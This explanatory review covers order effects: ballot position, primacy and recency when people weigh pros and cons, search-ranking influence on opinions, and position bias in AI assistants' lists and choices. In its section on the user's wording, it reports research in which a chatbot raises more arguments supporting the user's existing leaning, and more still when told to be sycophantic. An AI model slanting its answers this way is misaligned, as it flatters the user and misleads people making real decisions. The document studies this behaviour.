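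The effect may also be weaker when voters rank candidates. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) reports that in Oakland's 2022 ranked-choice election for mayor, being listed first made no significant difference to the average rank of nine of the ten candidates, though it could affect whether voters ranked a candidate at all. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* adds that some people rank in a pattern that follows the layout of the ballot. Changing the order moves these votes to other candidates without making voters choose more carefully.

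### Candidates' race and sex

First place helps some candidates more than others. Among non-incumbents, Freeder and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white candidates, a statistically significant difference. Women gained 1.5 points and men 1.3, which is not a significant difference.

The contrast was sharper for some combinations of race and gender. When a presidential election was held at the same time, non-white women gained 3.4 points from being listed first and white women gained 0.6. Across all the elections, first place raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine points and a white man's by just under 2.5.

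One explanation is that non-white candidates often have less money and media coverage, so the top of the ballot may bring them attention that better-known candidates already have. The difference between racial groups largely disappeared among current officeholders, which fits this explanation. But the difference was largest in the most Republican counties and negligible in the most Democratic ones, so stereotypes about candidates' politics may also play a part. The researchers used software to infer race and sex from names and had no data on individual voters, so they can't separate these explanations.

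### Which conditions carry over to an assistant

People often ask an assistant for options because they know little about them. A traveller asking about phone plans is like a voter faced with four unknown candidates for treasurer, in that both know little about the options and pick only one. A packing list is more like a set of ballot propositions, since the reader can accept or reject each item, and the Texas results suggest that order would matter less there.

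The assistant usually gives far more information than a ballot does. A price and two lines of description can help a reader choose a plan, as a party label helps a voter choose a candidate, and a familiar brand may help as a well-known officeholder's name does. This information should shrink the order effect if readers use it. It may not do so when two plans look equally good, because the reader then needs a tiebreaker, as New Hampshire's undecided voters perhaps did in 2016. If the attention explanation is right, little-known brands might gain more from first place than famous ones, but the ballot studies can't test that.

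Voters and people who ask an assistant also differ in motivation. Voters may face dozens of contests on one ballot, feel they ought to vote in all of them, and know that a single vote almost never decides the result. The traveller asked the question and will pay the bill, so has a reason to compare all four plans. But someone idly asking what to watch tonight has little more incentive to compare the options than a voter choosing a treasurer.

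A reader who doubts the first plan can also ask which one is cheapest abroad, or ask for the list again sorted by that price, while a voter in the booth has to work with the names on the ballot. Follow-up questions could reduce the effect of order by drawing attention back to plans C and D, but they could increase it if the reader only asks for more about plan A.

Finally, readers may take an assistant's order as advice. California holds its draw in public, so its voters have little reason to think the first name is the best. Even so, people can read meaning into an order nobody intended as a signal. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) examines North Carolina elections for judges in which the ballot showed no party labels. Some voters seem to have assumed that the parties came in the same order as in labelled contests, and voted for the wrong party's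 candidate when the order differed. The paper estimates the rate of such mistakes at about zero in contests with printed labels. A reader who has learned that an assistant lists the best plan first could make the same kind of mistake when the next list is alphabetical.

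## How order changes the weight of pros, cons and evidence

A voter or a phone customer picks one item from a list, but someone deciding whether to leave a job weighs the pros and cons against each other. Order then matters mainly by changing how much each item counts. A long commute may seem more or less important depending on what the reader has just read.

If people who read the pros first end up keener on leaving than people who read the cons first, the effect is primacy. If they end up less keen, it is recency, because the cons they read last had more influence. Listing the pros first therefore doesn't always make people keener on leaving.

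### Early experiments on impressions and trials

Solomon Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read students six adjectives describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. The group that heard the good qualities first formed the better impression. Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" can suggest careful thinking in someone intelligent and fault-finding in someone envious. Similarly, a pay cut may seem acceptable to someone who has just read three reasons to leave a job, but a decisive reason to stay to someone who reads about it first. Anderson and Barrios (1961) also reported primacy in impressions of personality.

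Language models don't reproduce this pattern reliably. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, had three models rate job candidates from lists of six adjectives, using 200 pairs of lists that differed only in whether the good or the bad qualities came first. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually gave both versions the same score. When the scores differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose good qualities came last. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 59% of pairs and favoured the candidate whose good qualities came first in 1.5%. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to use a model's ratings to predict how people will react to an order.

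Miller and Campbell (1959) tested how delay changes the effect of order. They gave students the two sides of a court case about damages, each as one block. The first side had the advantage when the blocks came back to back and the students gave their opinions a week later. The second side had the advantage when a week separated the blocks and the students gave their opinions right after the second block. The other two combinations of timing showed no clear effect.

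Forgetting could explain the recency, because people have had a week to forget the first case while the second is still fresh. An assistant gives its pros and cons together, so that kind of recency shouldn't arise. But someone who reads the list today and decides about the job next week is in the situation where Miller and Campbell found primacy.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a model that can produce either effect, depending on the task. A reader starts with a view between 0 (completely against) and 1 (completely in favour) and revises it after each argument:

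Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ is the view before argument k, and Sₖ is the view after it. The argument's strength, s(xₖ), runs from −1 to +1. R is the reference point, which is zero when people treat each argument as simply for or against. The weight wₖ is proportional to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for a pro, which is the distance from the earlier view to the top of the scale, and to Sₖ₋₁ for a con, which is the distance to the bottom.

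An argument has more impact when it contradicts what the reader currently thinks. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, reports that Hogarth and Einhorn expected the same piece of contrary evidence to have more impact on a stronger belief. Supporting evidence has less impact on a strong belief, because the belief is already near the top of the scale.

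Someone undecided about leaving a job starts with a view of 0.5. They read one pro of strength +0.5 and one con of strength −0.5. Each argument's weight equals the full distance between their current view and the end of the scale it pushes them toward.

- Pro, then con: the pro raises the view to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The con lowers it to 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.
- Con, then pro: the con lowers the view to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The pro raises it to 0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625.

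The reader ends up leaning towards staying in the first case and towards leaving in the second. The con halves the reader's current view, so it lowers a view of 0.75 by 0.375 but a view of 0.5 by only 0.25.

The two results differ by 0.25, the product of the two strengths (0.5 × 0.5). This gap is the same wherever the reader starts. Two weak arguments of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04. The gap would also be smaller for people who react less than fully to each argument.

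Order makes no difference when every argument is on the same side. A reader who starts at 0.5 and reads two pros, of strength 0.5 and 0.2, ends at 0.8 in either order. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) also says the model predicts strong recency for mixed information and no order effect for consistent information.

The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) support the prediction about mixed evidence. Participants showed recency, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product of strengths implies. The effect remained after training meant to help participants understand the task.

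All of this assumes that people revise their view after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in two other situations. In one, people see a short list of simple items and judge only at the end, as with Asch's adjectives. They form a view from the opening items and then don't adjust it enough. In the other, the list is so long that people tire and give the later items less weight. Short lists of complicated items produce recency instead, because people tend to revise their view as they go, even if nobody asks for it until the end.

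If an assistant lists three pros and three cons and explains each in a sentence or two, the list is short but complex. On this account, the reader will probably lean towards whichever side comes last. If the assistant gives only single words or short phrases, the reader might lean towards the side that comes first.

### Risks and benefits of a treatment

Doctors explaining a treatment also have to put either the risks or the benefits first. Bergus and Levin (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, tested both orders on 685 people in primary-care waiting rooms. Each person read a brochure about one of three treatments for disease of the carotid artery in the neck. Aspirin had low risks and low benefits, one operation had high risks and high benefits, and another had high risks and unknown benefits. A random half of the brochures gave the risks first.

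Order made a difference for aspirin. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings fell by 10.9 points among people who read the risks last and by 5.2 points among people who read them first. People who read the risks last were also less likely to consent, with an odds ratio of 2.27. If 80% of the people who read the risks first had agreed to take aspirin, about 64% of those who read them last would have agreed.

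The 5.7-point difference in ratings is much smaller than the gap in the worked example. The belief-adjustment model would produce a 5.7-point difference if the risks and benefits each had a strength of about 0.24.

Bergus and Levin found no order effect for the two operations. This fits the model poorly, because the model implies the largest gap when the arguments on both sides are strong, as they were for the high-risk, high-benefit operation. Perhaps people considering dangerous surgery weigh the risks carefully wherever they appear. The aspirin result may also have been partly luck. With three treatments tested, a result at the 0.02 level for one of them is weaker evidence than it would be if only that one had been tested, and a significant effect for aspirin alone doesn't establish that the order effect differs between treatments.

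A second trial found an effect in the same direction with a different drug. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) studied 663 women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent it. The women used a decision aid, which explains a patient's options and their likely consequences, and the researchers randomly varied several of its features. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of tamoxifen than women who learned about the benefits first.

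The effect disappeared among women who were also told their chances of having other health problems. It isn't clear why this helped. The information may have given the women an outside standard for judging whether a risk was large, so they relied less on comparing each block with the one before. An assistant could similarly add typical figures to a list, such as the usual commute in the area next to the commute for a new job, but this may not work as well as it did for tamoxifen.

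Both trials found recency when people took in the material as a two-part explanation. Survey researchers usually find primacy in printed lists, but what they know about how people pick an option can't be assumed to apply to how people weigh pros and cons. Recency isn't universal, since in *First Impressions*, the 2026 experiment with product reviews, an AI summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews.

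### Search rankings and opinions

Search results on a disputed question are also a list of arguments, but people open only some of them. The best-known experiments on how the order of results affects opinion are in Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

In the first four experiments, Americans read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in a past Australian election. They said whom they would vote for before and after using a mock search engine with 30 results over five pages. One group saw pages favouring Gillard at the top, another saw pages favouring Abbott there, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. The second and third experiments disguised the bias by moving one opposing page up to fourth or third place.

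The researchers reported the percentage increase in the number of people who supported the candidate their ranking favoured. In the first experiment, this number rose from 31 to 46 out of 68, an increase of 48.4%. That is a rise of 22 percentage points, the unit most ballot studies use.

| Experiment | Support for the favoured candidate, before and after | Gain | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
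| 1. One US city, no disguise | 45.6%, then 67.6% | 22 points | 48.4% |
| 2. One US city, opposing page in fourth place | 44.1%, then 72.1% | 28 points | 63.3% |
| 3. One US city, opposing page in third place | 44.1%, then 60.3% | 16 points | 36.7% |
| 4. Online, all US states, opposing page in third place | 50.1%, then 68.6% | 19 points | 37.1% |
| 5. India, during the 2014 election | About 33%, then 37% | About 3.5 points | 10.6% |

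The points in the Indian row are an estimate. That experiment had three candidates and three similar groups, so about a third of people probably started out supporting the candidate their ranking favoured.

The fifth experiment is the most realistic, because its 2,150 participants were undecided voters in the middle of a campaign. They already knew the candidates well, which may be why the effect was much smaller. In the fourth experiment, the published figure was also lower for people who knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than for people who knew little (38.7%).

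The paper's abstract gives the shift as 20% or more. In India the figure reaches 19.8% only if the researchers leave out 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured, and leaving them out is bound to raise the average. Later papers from Epstein's group, such as *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, also mention shifts of up to 80%. That figure was for moderate Republicans, whose shift was among the highest of many overlapping groups. The original paper describes these groups as "somewhat arbitrary".

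Still, gains of 16 to 28 points are far larger than any average in the ballot studies. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, another paper from the group, attributes this to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust whatever is there.

A simpler explanation is that people read mostly one side. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, where nearly everything favoured one candidate. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a later experiment of the same kind, people opened an average of 4.25 results. Someone who opens the top four results in a list sorted by viewpoint will read four articles that favour the same candidate. They may give each article equal weight and still change their mind.

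*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate the two explanations. It calls the influence of reading more from one side an "exposure effect" and keeps "order effect" for the extra weight people give to higher-ranked results. This use of "order effect" is narrow, because a ranking that changes people's opinions by changing what they open has still caused the change.

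The study's participants had only mild opinions on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each saw ten search results, half for and half against, ranked with one of three levels of bias. Most people changed their attitude after reading, but the change did not differ between the rankings. The researchers registered this test before collecting data, so the null result is harder to dismiss as one picked from many, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

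A further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. This evidence is weaker because the analysis was exploratory and people chose which results to open. Someone already becoming more favourable to zoos might have opened more articles supporting them.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) also found no effect of ranking bias on attitude change, this time over a series of searches. However, one kind of ranking led people to click on more results, and two kinds led them to look further down the page.

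These null results are compatible with Epstein and Robertson's findings, because a balanced page of ten results leaves less room for one-sided reading than 30 results that start with one side's case. The same contrast could apply to an assistant's answers. Most readers can take in three pros and three cons on one screen in any order, but if the assistant gives twelve linked articles sorted by viewpoint, the order may determine which side the reader sees.

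Readers may also look at fewer sources when an answer comes first. In one version of the *Answer Bot Effect* experiment, people who saw an answer box along with the search results opened 3.35 results on average, about a fifth fewer than people without the box. The favoured candidate's gain was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Arguments read aloud

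Someone driving to work might ask a voice assistant whether to leave their job. The order of the arguments could matter more here than on a screen, because the listener can't look back at the pros while hearing the cons. It is hard to say which side would gain.

People in telephone polls tend to favour the last answer they hear, which suggests recency. The belief-adjustment model also predicts recency if the listener revises their view after each argument. But Asch read his adjectives aloud and found primacy, so hearing a list does not by itself produce recency. Asch's task was also closer to weighing pros and cons, because his students formed an overall impression, while poll respondents picked one of two answers. However, his single words were much simpler than an argument about pay or career prospects.

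Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) give another reason to expect primacy. They suggest that a sighted person unused to getting information by ear might process only the first few sentences and draw a conclusion from them. They cite research in which such listeners recalled less and put more effort into understanding, which would leave less for critical thinking. They also cite evidence that people form a first judgment at the start of an utterance. People with visual impairments tend to be better at understanding speech, so order may affect them differently than it affects sighted people.

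These claims about spoken pros and cons are hypotheses. Ji and colleagues found little on voice systems when they reviewed research on cognitive biases in information seeking. One obstacle is that researchers can record where people look or click on a screen, but can't directly record which spoken sentences someone took in. Ji and colleagues propose using wearable sensors, including electrodes that record brain activity. To measure how order affects opinion, it would be enough to reverse the order of the arguments for half the listeners and ask everyone for a rating at the end.

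Delivery could also bias such a test, because people may find a confident voice more believable than a doubtful one. A recording that sounds surer about the pros could favor them in either order. Ji and colleagues suggest that an assistant could slow down when it discusses controversial opinions, to give listeners time to consider each side. Slower speech might reduce order effects if they come from lack of time to think, but it also lengthens the time between the first argument and the last.

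### Grouped, alternating and side-by-side lists

An assistant usually puts all the pros under one heading and all the cons under another. It could instead alternate between them, or set the options out in a table. The belief-adjustment model gives different results for these sequences. The table below uses two pros and two cons, all of strength 0.5, and a reader whose belief starts at 0.5 and is revised after each one.

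| Sequence | Final view | Final view if pros and cons trade places | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, pro, con, con | 0.219 | 0.781 | 0.562 |
| Pro, con, pro, con | 0.344 | 0.656 | 0.312 |
| Pro, con, con, pro | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0.188 |

Grouping each side's arguments together produces the largest gap between the sides, because the reader sees one side's entire case last. Alternating between the sides cuts the gap by almost half. Starting and ending with the same side cuts it further, although that side keeps an advantage.

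Alternating should also help if readers show primacy. In the grouped list, the pros come an average of two places before the cons. Alternating reduces that gap to one place, and the third sequence reduces it to zero, so a weight that rises or falls by the same amount at each place would favour neither side. These are calculations, and real readers may not behave this way. Someone who treats all the pros as a single argument, for instance, would revise their opinion only twice. An alternating list may also be harder to follow if the arguments don't pair up naturally.

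There is more evidence on tables, mostly from decision aids for patients. These tables usually give each option a column and each consequence a row. For the job decision, the columns could be "leave" and "stay", with rows for pay, commute and colleagues. The reader can then compare pay with pay instead of comparing a block of advantages with a block of drawbacks.

Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, collected ten studies in which patients or other users rated whether a decision aid was balanced. Six of the aids showed the options side by side, and between 71% and 96% of users rated them as completely balanced. The figures were 48% and 57% for the two aids without a side-by-side display, and 16% and 56% for the other two, whose format was unclear.

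That is a large difference, but the studies covered different decisions, from prostate cancer treatment to back pain, and nobody had randomly assigned the formats. Two of the six side-by-side studies had fewer than 20 participants. Two others, with the highest ratings of all, were about prostate cancer and had the same lead author. Better designers may also be more likely to use tables, so the ratings may partly reflect the quality of the rest of the aid.

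The ratings measure whether people felt that an aid was balanced, and people can feel this about a list whose order has influenced them. Abhyankar and colleagues say it is unclear whether side-by-side displays help people process information without bias, and they call for studies that compare formats directly. They also point out that a table's content can still be unbalanced, for example if the designer chooses only rows on which one option does well.

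A table also has an order. If someone is deciding whether to leave a job, either "leave" or "stay" has to be on the left, and either pay or commute has to be in the top row. If the new job pays better but has a longer commute, putting pay at the top presents the case for leaving first.

Readers seem able to notice when one side gets less space. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed online workers chat-style answers that varied in how many viewpoints they covered and how evenly they treated them. The workers found missing or unbalanced viewpoints easier to spot than factual errors. However, the researchers deliberately made the flaws easy to detect, and they did not test the order of the viewpoints. Readers might well notice that an answer has five pros and one con, yet see nothing unusual in a list with three of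 each and all the cons at the end.

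## What decides the order an assistant uses

An assistant that lists phone plans A to D may put A first because the user mentioned it first, or because it was at the top of a web page the assistant read. A's brand may have appeared more often in the model's training data, or the user may have sounded keen on it. The operator, the company that offers the assistant and writes its standing instructions, may want the cheapest plan listed first. The order also depends partly on chance. Several of these factors can affect the same answer, so researchers have to change one and hold the rest constant to see its effect.

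### The order of options in the question

The simplest test of position bias is to ask a model to choose between two options, then swap their order and ask again. Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia did this with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. They asked which of two sets of items, such as five countries, was more similar to a third set. According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), the models chose the set listed first in 63% of 5,447 prompts, and in 64.29% of 64,800 trials with a simpler setup. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. Labels also affected the choices, with the models preferring a set called B to one called C 74% of the time.

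The figure fell to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama when the researchers pooled the answers to prompts with randomly varied order, labels and wording. Pooling, like rotation, cancels out the advantage of first place, but the individual answers are as biased as before. Someone who asks an assistant once gets one of these individual answers, unless the developer's system runs the question several times and pools the answers before replying.

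The favoured position can also depend on how good the options are. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small models from 2024, on choosing between job applicants' CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to pick the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. With three options, their choices usually moved to later positions as quality fell, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured the middle one. Satisficing might explain a weaker preference for the first option as quality falls, but it wouldn't explain a preference for the last.

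A model that always picks the first option may be breaking a tie, or it may have a slight preference that the order overrides. Suppose it scores plan A at 5 and plan B at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. A wins when it is first (5.2 against 5.1), and B wins when it is first (5.3 against 5). The model seems indifferent, but it picks the worse plan whenever A comes first, which is half the time if the order is random.

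To test whether position was overriding a real preference, Yin and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and asked many times with the options in both orders. If one option won more than half of all the trials, the model preferred it. At the lowest temperature, the models chose between two colours by position at least 98% of the time. At a higher temperature, a real preference appeared in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level.

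Position affects newer models less on questions that have a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to thousands of exam questions in each of four positions. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, varied by 3.6 points between its best and worst positions, compared with 15.3 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. But language made a large difference, and GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on a smaller set of questions in Chinese.

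The order of options still affects the answers of GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, when it doesn't reason in text first. In *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average, ranging from 5.9% for sorting bank customers' queries to 27.7% for hard exam questions. The paper also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on lists of 20 options. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the model's confidence in its top option was lowest, and 7% when it was highest. Position could therefore matter a lot when an assistant chooses among four phone plans that suit the user about equally well.

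Large models that reason at length seem to have the least order bias, but a developer can't assume that a "think step by step" instruction will remove it from a small model. Li and colleagues found almost no bias in "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models explained their reasoning before choosing, and the bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined models that grade texts. On one set of stories, the bias of GPT-OSS-20B fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose a little at high effort.

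### Search results and product listings

An assistant that searches the web receives sources in the search engine's order. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moving that document between five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points in any of four languages. A strong model can find a fact nearly anywhere in what it reads, but the experiment doesn't show which source it would mention first.

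Shopping is a harder test because there is often no single right product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position biases in AI shopping agents. These biases differed between companies' models and could change when a company upgraded its model. A listing that did well with one version might therefore do badly with the next, even if nothing on the page changed.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was weaker, and they were least likely to inspect the ones in the middle, which isn't true of people. Position affected their final choice mostly when they were set to low reasoning effort, and higher effort reduced the middle listings' disadvantage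 in every model that had it. A model's position bias can therefore depend on a setting the user may never see.

If an assistant never opens a product's listing, it has less information for deciding whether to recommend that product. The order of products on a shop's page could then affect which ones the assistant includes, as well as the order it puts them in.

### From reading a list to writing one

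In most of these tests the model picks one item, whereas an assistant often writes out a whole list. A bias in reading can carry over to the list in two simple ways. The model may rate the first item it reads more highly and so put it on top. Or it may repeat the order it was given because nothing in the request suggests another.

Researchers have shown directly that input order can carry over into answers, including in current models. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) used Indian mutual funds, which each come in a Direct and a Regular version with the same investments but different fees. A question about a fund's return therefore has two correct answers unless the user says which version they own. The researchers gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, data on both versions and varied which came first.

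Of the 145 answers that gave both returns, 130 began with the version in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which version led in 61 of 84 matched pairs. Even the most careful models followed the column order. Greater ability may not help much, since neither order is wrong. The layout also seems to have affected Grok 4.7's wording. The model called the Regular version "the standard plan" in eight of the ten answers that listed it first, and in none that listed it second.

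Longer lists show the same dependence, at least in an older model. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank films for a user, then reversed the list of candidates and asked again. About 84% of pairs kept their relative order with ten films, and about 74% did with 30.

Some of that change is chance, because a model can rank the same films differently on a second try. In one set of lists, repeated rankings of the ten films agreed on about 95% of pairs when the input order stayed fixed. Reversing the input order cut the agreement to about 82%, so most of the change came from the input order.

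In these experiments, the assistant received the items to list. In an ordinary chat answer, it may read a dozen web pages, pull out product names and write its own descriptions. The order of the pages probably influences the order of the products too, but this is an inference from the experiments.

Training may be a third influence on order, though this is more speculative. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the assistant learns to produce ones that score higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and argues that training could teach it to the assistant. The assistant might then tend to use a certain order even when the user supplies no list.

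Language models have habits about where they place options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) recorded where ten models put the correct answer when they wrote multiple-choice questions. Llama models often put it at A, while Gemini models preferred B and C. Nearly all the models used D too rarely. Without the letters, the models placed the correct answer closer to the start of the list.

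The models also seemed to plan where to put the correct answer. The researchers could partly predict its position from a model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written any options. By altering that state in Llama 3.2 3B, they moved the correct answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases. Writing quiz options is closer to listing phone plans than planning a rhyme is, though a quiz has one correct answer and a list of plans may not.

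### Familiar names

When someone asks for a cordless drill without naming any brands, the model has to take the names from its training or from a search. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned search off and asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for up to five brands in each of five categories. They made each request 40 times to each model, in separate conversations, and collected 1,200 lists.

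The drill brands DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list. DeWalt consistently ranked highest, with Bosch and Ryobi lower down. The well-known brands Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared.

The study scored a brand's prominence as 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, with 0 for brands left out, so the score combines inclusion with order. How often people searched for a brand on Google was the best predictor of its prominence, followed by how much they discussed it online. Fame alone doesn't explain the results. Disney Cruise Line is much better known than Viking by the study's measure, yet the models almost never recommended Disney and often put Viking high on the list.

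Brands that people search for and discuss are probably also common in training data, but the researchers didn't count names in that data. The links are also only correlations. A drill that builders like may attract searches, online discussion and recommendations without any of these causing the others.

### The user's wording and leaning

A more detailed request can bring in brands that an assistant leaves out when the user names only the product category. When Malthouse and colleagues described a plausible buyer, such as someone who watches YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the drill lists. It appeared in 81.3% when the request borrowed language from the company's marketing. The models evidently had information about Craftsman even when they left it out.

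The user's opinion can similarly influence which arguments appear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from a set of 30 and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Overall, it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

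Someone who says they are inclined to leave their job might therefore get five pros of leaving and three cons, while someone inclined to stay gets the reverse. Always listing pros first would not remove this difference. The study measured which arguments the chatbot included, not their order. Arguments that support the person's leaning could plausibly also come earlier, but this remains to be tested. A one-sided list also doesn't necessarily strengthen that leaning, since the chats on average moved people's choices away from it.

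Retrieved pages may limit the user's influence. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much weight 27 models gave to a user's claim and a document's claim. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results are only indirect evidence about a list of pros and cons.

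### Instructions from the operator

Operators can influence order by telling the model how to sort items or by sorting them with ordinary software. Instructions can also change the content. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more sycophantic (more agreeable and flattering), the gap between supporting and opposing arguments grew from 29 to 59 points.

Telling models that order didn't matter made no significant difference in Brucks and Toubia's experiments. Tang and colleagues had more success telling models to spread the correct answers roughly evenly over A, B, C and D. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro then showed almost no bias on two of the three kinds of question, though small models still did poorly. A model can work toward an even spread as it writes, but it may be unable to detect that first place has influenced its judgment.

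The even spread would be hard to reproduce in a chat product. The quiz models wrote many questions in response to a single instruction, so they could put one answer at A and the next at C. An assistant answering thousands of people separately has no record of which plan it put first for the others.

Another option is to ask for one item at a time. Bito and colleagues did this with Llama, removing each chosen film from the candidates before asking again. With 30 films, agreement between the rankings from the original and reversed inputs rose from about 74% of pairs to 85%. The method also made book recommendations more stable, but they matched users' ratings less well. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a financial assistant should first list the version of a fund the investor already owns, but they didn't test this rule.

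### Chance

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that SparkToro's study of recommended brands included 2,961 runs. The same list came back in the same order only about once in 1,000 runs. According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro considers tracking positions in these lists effectively meaningless because they are so unstable.

That is reasonable advice for a company that has checked its position once, but it doesn't mean that every brand is equally likely to come first. An assistant could recommend the same seven brands every time, with brand X first and the other six in random order. Those six can appear in 720 orders, so a second answer would match the first about once in 720 times. The list would look almost as unstable as SparkToro's, yet X would be first in 100% of answers, compared with about 14% if every brand had an equal chance.

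The drill lists roughly follow this pattern, since the same five brands always appear and one of them tends to come first. An auditor therefore has to count how often each item comes first over many runs, which is different from how often the whole list repeats.

A stable answer can still be biased. GPT-6 Luna gives the same answer when an identical request is repeated, but shuffling the options changes many of its answers. Setting a model's randomness to zero would make its lists more repeatable, but the plan it tends to list first would then come first nearly every time.

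### The Dutch voting-advice test

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested how chatbots rank political parties. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three parties that matched best (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025).

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots giving voting advice put one of two parties, the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, first in more than 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%. The authority also compared the chatbots with two established online voting tools and concluded that the chatbots' advice was unreliable and biased.

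If each of the 15 parties in parliament had come first equally often, these two would have had about 13% of the first places between them, compared with the 56% they got. Together they had just over a third of the vote in opinion polls. Neither figure is quite the right benchmark, because the correct share depends on what the fictitious voters wanted. The result would be accurate if 56% of them had agreed most with one of these two parties.

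Better evidence of a skew comes from voters whose best match was another party. According to the authority's report, as quoted in Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*, chatbots almost never mentioned some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly. Reordering the three names would not have helped those voters, because the correct party was not on the list.

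The test doesn't identify the cause. The two parties may have been especially prominent in the models' training data or in retrieved pages, or the models may have sorted voters too crudely into left and right. The profiles were invented and nobody read the advice before voting, so the test also doesn't show whether real voters would follow the first suggestion, look up all three parties or ignore the list.

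## Whether readers follow an assistant's order

Only a few studies have tested whether the first item in an assistant's answer has an advantage, as the first name on a ballot often does. The best experiment, which showed books on cards in a chat window, found an advantage of about seven percentage points for the first book. An observational study of ordinary conversations found no advantage for brands that assistants named first.

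### A random book at the front

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each search by the assistant returned five books, one of which a program had marked at random as "sponsored". In the group that tested position, the assistant showed the sponsored book first in a carousel, and every book had its original catalogue description.

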